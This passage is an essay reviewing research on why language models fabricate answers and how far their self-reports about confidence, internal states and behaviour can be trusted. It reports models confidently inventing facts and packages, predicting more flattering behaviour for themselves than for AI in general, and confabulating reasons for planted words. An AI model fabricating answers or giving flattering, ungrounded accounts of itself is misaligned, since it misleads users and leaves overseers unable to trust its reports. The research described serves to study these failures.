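The original version of the theory, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, also defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a "fact" there is whatever the source of the training text could contain. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a true sentence missing from Wikipedia would count as a hallucination, and a false sentence in it would count as a fact. The later papers avoid part of this problem by assuming that the training text contains no falsehoods. Real training text contains many, so according to those papers, real error rates should be higher.

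### Tests on which guessing pays

After pretraining, developers train a model further to be helpful and accurate, which removes many errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many fabrications remain because of how developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday therefore earns 1/365 of a point on average, more than "I don't know" would. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine score answers as simply right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may earn less than a helpful answer with factual errors.

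The 2026 paper shows the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many false answers as GPT-5-mini.

The remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and say so in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 3 and declining earns 0, a model with probability p of being right can expect

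p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

points from answering. This is above zero only if p is above 0.75. To set the threshold at any other level t, the penalty should be t/(1 − t). (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but its own formula gives 3, as the 2026 version has it.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | −1 | −4 |
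| 75% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

With no penalty, every number in the column is positive, so guessing always improves the expected score. Stating the penalty matters because a question alone doesn't show whether a wrong answer would be harmless or dangerous. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add stated penalties to the tests they already compete on, because separate tests of hallucination get little attention.

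Accuracy scores do give models an incentive to guess, but the paper doesn't measure how much fabrication this causes. GPT-5-mini, for instance, declined most of the questions even though declining lowers a model's accuracy score. Users also rarely tell a model how serious a mistake would be for them.

A penalty also helps only if a model has a usable estimate of its chance of being right. In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues ran SimpleQA on four leading models (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5). The models generally declined more questions when the instructions set a higher confidence threshold. But at the thresholds that correspond to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored worse than a model that never answered, because they still answered many questions on which their chance of being right was too low.

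### A familiar name and an unfamiliar fact

Some of these misjudged answers may come from a mechanism that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognizable ideas, and traced how these features affect each other and the answer.

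The researchers found that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default when someone asks the model a question. If the question contains a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, the basketball player, "known entity" features suppress the default and the model answers. If the name is unfamiliar, the default stays active and the model declines. The researchers tested this by asking about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, while artificially switching on the "known entity" features. The model answered that he played chess.

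The same thing can happen without any intervention. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* notes that the features for known entities sometimes override the refusal incorrectly. A name can be familiar from thousands of documents even if none of them contains the fact in question. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that other people had written. His name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, so the model gave a likely title instead.

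This fits the theory of one-off facts well. Pretraining enables the model to produce a plausible date or title for anybody, and later training teaches it to decline to answer when it doesn't recognize the person. But recognizing a person is only a rough sign of having learned a particular fact about them.

Switching the features on and off changed the answers, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. This evidence comes from one small model and simple questions, but Ferrando and colleagues also identified corresponding features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, according to *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. By changing these features, they could make the model refuse questions about people and things it knew, or invent details about ones it didn't. They had found the features in the version of Gemma not yet trained for conversation,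 so the later training seems to have used a distinction the model already made.

The phrasing of a question also affects how often models fabricate. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six older open models about concepts that don't exist. The models wrongly affirmed a concept 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed, but invented a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Much like asking split-brain patients why they acted, the second question presupposes that there is an answer to give. The gap suggests that models often have information that could prevent a fabrication but don't use it when they answer.

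### Asking a model how sure it is

Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, report that a model's stated confidence is a misleading guide to whether it has invented an answer. Models in four families (OLMo-3, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Mistral) stated higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers.

They measure this with the AUC ("area under the curve"). If every correct answer is paired with every wrong one, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the model was more confident of the correct answer, with ties counting as half. It is 1 if confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones perfectly and 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Mason and Anand found values from 0.28 to 0.36, so the model was more confident of the wrong answer in about two pairs out of three.

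That would be an alarming result, but the paper gives hardly any details. It has no table of confidence by model, no sample size for this test and no account of how the researchers turned the models' replies into numbers. The main experiments used small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

The models' confidence also depended on the kind of question. Mason and Anand describe five kinds: common facts, strange but true facts (wombats produce cube-shaped droppings), plausible inventions such as a syndrome with a made-up name, obvious inventions, and questions nobody could answer, such as what is in the next room. Confidence was moderate on the true facts and highest on the plausible inventions. Reported uncertainty was higher on the unanswerable questions, as it should be.

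The mixture could produce the result. Suppose a model always states 60% confidence on true facts, 80% on plausible inventions and 30% on unanswerable questions, and gets only the true facts right. If the wrong answers are all about plausible inventions, the AUC is 0. If they are all about unanswerable questions, it is 1. If seven in ten are about plausible inventions, it is 0.3, close to the figure Mason and Anand report. So the finding may show that certain questions reliably mislead small models, and not that the models are generally more confident when they are wrong.

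A confidence signal that was reliably backwards would still be useful. Someone could trust the model more when it claimed to be less sure, and an AUC of 0.28 would become 0.72. This works only if the reversal holds for new questions and new models, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that models' answers about their own knowledge helped predict whether they were right. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 80% were correct. Further training made its calibration worse. OpenAI measured calibration using the model's internal probabilities, which can differ from the confidence it states in words.

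Good calibration wouldn't prevent fabrication by itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it gave only false answers and always stated 0% confidence in them.

### What the proofs rule out

Mason and Anand also offer a proof that nobody can fix the problem by looking only at a model's text. They imagine someone asking what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay. If the study exists, an honest model should report its conclusion, and if it doesn't, the model should decline to answer. A model that receives only the question behaves the same way in both cases. To be honest at least 90% of the time in each, it would have to answer with a probability of at least 0.9 and decline with a probability of at least 0.9, but the two probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

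The arithmetic is right, but the proof compares one fixed model in two worlds. The training text in the first world might include the study or papers that cite it, while the training text in the second would not, so models trained in the two worlds could answer the same question differently. The proof therefore covers only differences between worlds that left no trace in the training text or the question, and no source could detect those, just as the deceived twin couldn't detect the demon.

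A second proof concerns training. If the people or programs that grade answers lack the resources to check whether a study exists, they have to give a plausible answer the same grade whether or not it does, so the grades can't teach the model to tell the two cases apart. This limit also applies to scoring with penalties, because a grader has to know the right answer before deducting points for a wrong one. But the proof doesn't rule out that a model might learn when to hold back from questions with known answers, and then do the same on questions that nobody has checked.

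### Signals besides the model's word

Mason and Anand recommend looking at a by-product of the calculation instead. At every step a language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are:

H = −Σ p × log p

If one word has all the probability, the entropy is zero. With logarithms to base 2, two equally likely words give an entropy of 1, and 365 equally likely dates give about 8.5. When a model invents a birthday, the entropy should therefore often be high, even if the finished sentence sounds certain.

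The test gave four models 200 questions, half with known answers and half designed to trigger fabrication. Entropy separated the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones with an AUC of 0.757. This figure doesn't take into account whether the models' answers were right, so it isn't directly comparable with the result for stated confidence.

A more practical test measured how much entropy helps someone who can check only some of the answers. Without any checking, the models responded correctly 75.8% of the time, counting a refusal as correct when there was no answer. If someone picked 30% of the responses at random and corrected every error among them, the figure would rise to about 83%. Picking the longest responses, which anyone can identify from the text alone, raised it to 87.6%, since fabrications tend to be wordy. Picking by entropy raised it to 90.2%.

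One of the tested models also helped to grade the answers. An author compared 80 of the grades with his own judgment and agreed with 75. The paper's figure captions are inconsistent, since one describes plausible fabrications as high in entropy and another describes fabrications as low in entropy. Mason and Anand found that invented references had lower entropy than real ones, because a model can produce something like "Smith et al., 2024" very fluently. For references, looking up whether they exist works better than measuring entropy.

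Besides measuring entropy, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activity inside a model and predicts whether its answer will be correct. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that this activity carries information about accuracy. The features for known entities in Claude and Gemma are further evidence that models can internally distinguish what they have learned about from what they haven't. But users of commercial models usually see only the text, so these checks are mostly available to the developers.

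Anyone can ask the same question twice, though. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that a model without the relevant knowledge often gives incompatible answers on different attempts, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Kalai and colleagues used this inconsistency in their test of the four leading models. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first one, and otherwise it declined. The percentages below are calculated from their published scores and may be off by a point.

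| Model | One answer: correct / wrong / declined | Two answers must agree: correct / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 / 28 / 1 | 61 / 9 / 30 |
| GPT-5 | 49 / 44 / 7 | 42 / 14 / 44 |
| Grok 4 | 49 / 47 / 4 | 36 / 15 / 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 / 30 / 33 | 34 / 20 / 46 |

With the agreement check, GPT-5 gave 30 fewer wrong answers and 7 fewer correct ones per 100 questions. The share of its answers that were correct rose from 53% to about 75%. Claude Opus 4.5 improved less, possibly because it already declined a third of the questions and tended to repeat its remaining errors. Checking for agreement can't catch a mistake that a model makes every time. The results still show that the models' own output contains useful information about their errors.

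GPT-5-mini provides more evidence of this. When the instructions told it to make its best guess, it stopped declining and answered nearly everything. Its correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, while its wrong ones rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. So fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, compared with more than four in ten of those it had been willing to give before. Whatever made it decline was a good, though imperfect, guide to what it didn't know. (Whether a model can report other facts about its internal states is a separate question.)

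### Fabrication rates in 2026

The rate of fabrication depends on which questions are asked and on the total that the fabrications are divided by. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models recommend software packages that don't exist. Such recommendations are dangerous because a criminal can publish harmful code under an invented name and wait for programmers to install it. Depending on the model, between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of all packages mentioned were invented. The best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, had a rate of 3.59% in an earlier study, so by this measure the best models had not improved in two years.

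GPT-5.4-mini had the worst rate per package but the best rate per response, at 2.15%. It refused 31.5% of the requests, and a refusal contains no invented packages. Without the refusals, its rate per response rises to about 3.1%.

Hallucination rates are much higher on tests of obscure knowledge. Live in the Future, a website, repeats figures from the testing company Artificial Analysis that put the rate at 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that a model failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so its 86% rate means that it was wrong on about 37% of the whole test and declined about 6%.

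It is easy to make a model decline more often, but it may then withhold useful answers. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 50 questions. Instructing the model to decline when evidence was missing eliminated all its fabrications, but it also declined 10% of the questions it could have answered. *PhantomBench* likewise found that models that declined more questions about invented concepts tended to decline more about real ones.

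Search can reduce fabrication without this drawback by supplying the missing fact, and Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it did. But search helps only if the model uses it. In late 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three confident, wrong expansions, none of which came from a web search. Search results can also be false or irrelevant, and a search doesn't help a model count the letters in a word. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* adds that some questions have no answer that anyone could find. If nobody ever published a person's birthday, a model that searches for it will find nothing, and a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" will still reward it for naming a date.

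## Language models that describe their own workings

A language model can answer questions about itself as fluently as questions about birthdays, and with as little evidence. Its training text contains many people's descriptions of their own thoughts, as well as articles about how language models work. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may accurately call itself a transformer, the usual design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so. It can give that answer without examining its own design, just as the man who had lost his colour vision could say that spinach is green without seeing its colour.

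*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) counts a self-report as introspection only if it is both accurate and grounded. A report can be accurate without being grounded if it doesn't depend on the fact it describes.

Lindsey adds two conditions. First, the state must influence the report inside the model, not through words the model has already produced. A model that has mentioned the sea in three consecutive sentences could infer from them that it is preoccupied with the sea, but any reader could infer the same. Second, the model must register the state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to produce the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and continue with "love" because that is now the most likely next word. The answer is accurate,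 and the state it describes caused it, but the model may not have represented the fact that it was thinking about love.

Psychologists can rarely test for grounding by directly changing a person's mental state, but anyone with full access to a language model can change the numbers inside it while it runs.

### Adding a concept to the calculation

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every chunk of text as a long list of numbers, called activations, and some patterns in these numbers correspond to concepts. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, used such patterns to test nine of the company's Claude models. For the concept of bread, the steps were roughly these:

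1. Give the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and record its activations just before it answers.
2. Record the activations for 100 other words in the same way, and subtract their average from the recording for bread. The remaining pattern represents bread and leaves out what all the prompts have in common.
3. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half the trials.
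4. Add the bread pattern to the activations at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
5. Ask the same question without adding anything.

An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injected thought, and named the right concept. The model also had to report noticing something before it mentioned the concept, so that it couldn't just be reacting to its own words. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, said its mental state felt like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer.

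| Models | Detected and named the concept | Claimed an injection when there was none |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 20% | 0 in 100 trials |
| The other seven released models | lower rates, and some not at all | 0 in 100 trials |
| Versions trained to avoid refusing requests | varied | often, for some models |
| Models with pretraining only | no more often than they raised false alarms | fairly often |

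Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm". Models usually failed to report weak injections. Strong injections made a model talk about the concept instead of reporting it, so a model with the pattern for vegetables added might reply that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Sometimes a model denied detecting anything even though the concept affected its words, as when it added that the ocean remained calm.

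These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". Suppose half the trials contain an injection, and treat every failure as a "no". A model that detects 20% of injections and never raises a false alarm says "no" on 80% of the trials with an injection and all of those without. After a "no", the probability of an injection is therefore

0.8 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.44,

which is hardly lower than the original 0.5. Now suppose that the true false-alarm rate is 3%, about the highest that fits comfortably with none in 100. After a "yes", the probability is still 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.03), or about 87%.

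The 20% is also a best case, because Lindsey tried several strengths and many layers and reports the combination that worked best, which used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The best of many results usually overstates the true rate a little. But a differently worded prompt gave a similar rate, 18% of 50 trials. That prompt also addressed the concern that the injection might make the model more likely to claim to detect a thought, since doing so would let it talk about bread. The new prompt allowed the model to talk about any concept even if it detected nothing.

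The injections didn't make the model say "yes" more often when Lindsey asked unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, so they weren't just making it agree with everything. But the model had to be told what to look for. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said "yes" in 42% of the trials with an injection and 20% of those without, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

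### Taking credit for a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments didn't mention injections. The model had to read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but the experimenter filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say the word, the model usually called it an accident. If the experimenter had added the bread pattern while the model was reading the sentence, the model was more likely to say it had meant the word. Adding the pattern after the reply had no such effect.

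This is good evidence that the model's answer depends on comparing the word with something like an earlier intention. The answer is still misleading, because the experimenter chose the word and planted the intention. A report can depend on the right state and be wrong about where that state came from. In one case the model also invented an explanation for why bread had come to mind, much as people invented reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

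A different layer worked best here, one slightly over halfway through the model. Noticing an injected concept and recognizing one's own words therefore probably rely on separate mechanisms, so a model may do one well and the other badly.

### An obsession planted in the prompt

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that a model can't learn about an injection from its prompt, but they dispute what the model's answer means. In the original experiment, "someone changed my activations" and "something unusual is going on" were true on exactly the same trials, so a model that detected only that something was unusual would have got the same score.

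To separate the two, they added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept but they injected nothing. They used open models because outsiders can't alter Claude's activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original pattern, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But when the only possible answers were "injection" and "nothing", the models often answered "injection" on the gaslight trials too.

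That result alone isn't very damaging, because something had pushed the model toward a concept, so "nothing" would have been a poor answer too. The fairer test added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen strongly favored "nothing". Gemma 3 27B also did well on the original task but failed this one.

These models' reports may be grounded in something unusual about their processing without showing that anyone tampered with it. A smoke alarm that goes off for steam as well as smoke has a similar limit, because someone who hears it can't conclude that there is a fire. Lindsey also suggests that the mechanism might detect anomalies, so the two papers agree on more than their titles imply. They differ on how much the success rate shows, and the open models' failures don't settle whether Claude would make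 the same mistake.

Singh and colleagues also ask for more than a reliable causal connection. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations are unusually large. The rule could catch most injections, but it wouldn't represent its own state as a state, which they think introspection in the strong sense requires. They concede that even a perfect score on their three-way test wouldn't prove that a model introspects in this sense. Lindsey imposes a similar requirement and claims only indirect evidence that Claude meets it.

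I think this requirement matters less to someone deciding whether to rely on a report than knowing what triggers the report. The simple rule is reliable for detecting large activations, whether or not we call it introspection. Relying on it for anything else would be dangerous, because it would miss small but important changes and raise an alarm over large, harmless ones. Singh and colleagues propose testing for this by making activations large without tampering, and by tampering in ways that don't produce large activations.

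### Passing a test by reading the question

Some earlier tests didn't require a model to use its internal states. Ji-An and colleagues gave a model sentences about everyday conduct, such as telling a baby that one loved or hated her. They labelled each sentence according to the model's activations, showed the model some of the labels, and asked it to predict the rest. The model did well, but it didn't need to read its own activations to do so, because the labels largely depended on whether the sentence described something wrong, which it could learn from the text. When Singh and colleagues repeated the test with an arbitrary pattern of activations unrelated to the sentences' meaning, accuracy fell to about what the model could have achieved by always guessing the more common label.

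Researchers found the same problem in a test of conflicting beliefs. A model has learned that the capital of France is Paris, but the prompt contains evidence that it is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations favoured each city and asked the model to predict which of three grades the result fell into. For the strength of the true belief, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. A simple classifier that received only the names "France" and "Rome" scored 50% and 57% respectively. It had no access to the conflicting evidence, so it could not have been observing a conflict of beliefs.

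A test of a language model's self-knowledge needs a competitor that has the same information but no access to the model's internal workings. If the competitor does as well, the model's success doesn't show that it used that access. The model may still have used it to find something it could also have worked out from the question.

### How happy are you, from 0 to 9?

An injected concept is a strong, artificial disturbance, and researchers can choose the strength that gives the best result. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) instead studied states that arise in ordinary conversation. Anthropic already asks its models for numerical ratings of one such state, their own sentiment, when it assesses their welfare.

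The study used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. To measure wellbeing, the researchers told a model to answer neutral questions happily or sadly, and found the direction in its activations that best separated the two. They used this direction as a probe to score how far the activations lean toward "happy". They then ran 100 conversations of ten turns with each model and asked for a rating at every turn. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that it couldn't affect later turns.

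They also read the probe twice, once over the model's last response and once just before the model gave its rating. Someone questioning the model would want to know about the first reading, but the rating hardly followed it. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive relationship, the first reading explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings, while the second explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, average ratings of wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the probe readings fell.

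Asking the model to rate its mood shifted the probe's reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the last response caused an equally large shift, so some of the shift may come from preparing to give a number and have little to do with mood. Either way, the model's activations when it gives its rating differ considerably from those during the conversation it is supposed to be rating.

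The ratings are still partly grounded in the model's internal states. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed a model's activations along the direction for a state, its rating of that state moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations. But the ratings also respond to too much else. A rating was more closely related to the probe for its own state than to any of the other three probes in only 9 of the 32 combinations. The model's ratings of its own state also rose and fell with its ratings of how the user seemed, almost as closely as with its ratings of "the assistant". Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings did not follow the earlier probe readings any more closely.

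The probes may measure how cheerful the text sounds rather than any state behind it, and the later reading may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. But a rating that doesn't even match the tone of the model's last response is a poor measure of the model's state during the conversation. This is compatible with Lindsey's results, because a model can detect one strong, unexpected pattern on a fifth of trials and still be unable to accurately rate a faint one that has lasted ten turns.

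### Predicting what one would do

People often want to know how a model would behave, for example whether it would lie under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) used nine sets of behavioural tests to measure how well nine models predict their own behaviour. They tested three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

In one set of tests, Blandfort and Pawar measured how often a model gave in when a user insisted that its correct exam answers were wrong. They measured this rate for each subject and asked the model to predict it. They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, and a model that gives the same prediction throughout scores 0.

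They also asked each model the same questions about capable AI agents in general. The averages over all the tests were:

| What the model was given | Predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Seeing the questions helped, but a model that described AI in general instead of itself would have done at least as well. Records of past behaviour didn't give models an advantage over outsiders either. A model given its own record on other parts of a test scored 0.19, while a separate model acting as analyst scored 0.28 with the same record.

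The most direct evidence comes from comparing each model's predictions with every model's behaviour. Predictions that models made about themselves from the exact questions had an average correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. (Averaging the other models' predictions gave an even better forecast of a model's behaviour, at 0.35 against 0.24 for its own prediction. That comparison is less fair, because averaging many answers cancels out some of their random errors.)

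This would be unsurprising if all models behaved alike, since a description of one would then fit the rest. On a test of knowledge they nearly did, with only about 4% of the reliable variation specific to a model. But on tests of whether an agent follows a company's policy, that share reached about 97%, so a model that knew itself could have described much that was specific to it. The models also gave consistent answers when Blandfort and Pawar repeated the questions. This doesn't show that the models were describing themselves, since a fixed idea of what AI assistants are like would also produce consistent answers.

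Asking about "you" did change the answers in one way, by making them more flattering. On tests where a high rate is bad, models that had only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When models saw the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. Someone worried about a model's behaviour would learn as much, and get less flattering answers, by asking it about AI agents in general. Measuring the behaviour of similar models works better. Their average correlated at 0.53 with the model's own behaviour.

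The newest models in the study were no better at describing themselves, though the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out a small improvement. Lindsey found that the most capable models did best at detecting injected concepts. The two findings may be compatible, because an injected concept is active in the model while it answers, whereas a tendency to give in to a user 30% of the time is spread over hundreds of conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single pass through the model represents such a tendency. If they are right, a model could be good at detecting its present state and still have no representation of that rate to draw on when asked how often it gives in.

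Training a model on a record of its own behaviour might supply the missing information. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models this way, the models' predictions about themselves improved for the kind of question used in training, but not more broadly. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it.

### Gregor Samsa's washing machine

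A disposition may be easier to report if the model uses the same stored information every time it acts on it. Atkinson and colleagues created such dispositions by training models to choose things for fictional characters, including washing machines for Gregor Samsa, who wakes up as an insect in Kafka's *Metamorphosis*. Each machine has five attributes, such as noise and price, and each character has a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one. The value of a machine is

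value = Σ weight × (amount − lowest amount) / (highest amount − lowest amount).

Suppose Samsa's weights are −100 for noise and −40 for price, ignoring the other three. A machine 20% of the way up the noise range and 90% of the way up the price range is worth −20 − 36 = −56. One 70% of the way up the noise range and 30% of the way up the price range is worth −70 − 12 = −82, so the model should choose the first machine for him.

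Training shows the model which machine is the right choice, but never the weights. Researchers then estimate the weights from its choices and ask it, in a separate conversation where it can't read those choices, what weights it used. Because the weights are random, it can't work them out from what people or AI assistants usually prefer. Singh and colleagues describe previous experiments by Plunkett and others in which two versions of GPT-4o reported weights that correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlation to about 0.75 for new characters.

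Atkinson and colleagues found that accurate reports can also develop without such examples. They trained Qwen3 32B on the choices of 100 characters:

| Training steps | Correlation between the intended weights and its choices | Correlation between its choices and its reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After 1,000 training steps, the model already chose well but couldn't describe how it was choosing. The researchers disabled parts of what each version had learned and found that the preferences were five or six layers earlier in the later version. They suggest that a preference has to be available early enough for the model's existing machinery to put it into words. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 reported its preferences much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

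They then looked for a way to tell whether a model's reports were accurate without reading them. They made 32 pairs of models and trained both models in each pair on the same choices for one new character. One started from the 1,000-step version and reported inaccurately, and the other started from the 3,000-step version and reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained material contributed to its choices and to its reports. They compared the two patterns using a similarity score that is 1 if the patterns match and around 0 if they are unrelated.

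The average score was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. To check that the shared parts mattered, the researchers ranked parts by their importance for one task, switched on only the top ones and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the trained effect. This supports the idea that their choices and reports come from the same stored preference. It also helps answer the objection to the GPT-4o experiments that a model might have learned a separate fact about its preferences and be repeating it.

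The score isn't yet reliable enough to establish that a particular model reports accurately. The accurate reporters' scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with 0.10 for the inaccurate ones. If both groups' scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen accurate reporter would outscore a randomly chosen inaccurate one only about 82% of the time. The two groups also had different starting points, so the score may partly reflect other changes between 1,000 and 3,000 steps.

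Atkinson and colleagues raise the possibility that an accurate reporter with a low score is a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but not grounded in the preference behind its choices. Its answers would look as good as any other accurate reporter's until something changed the preference but not the report. Further training could do this, so a model that once described Samsa's taste in washing machines correctly would need testing again after every update.
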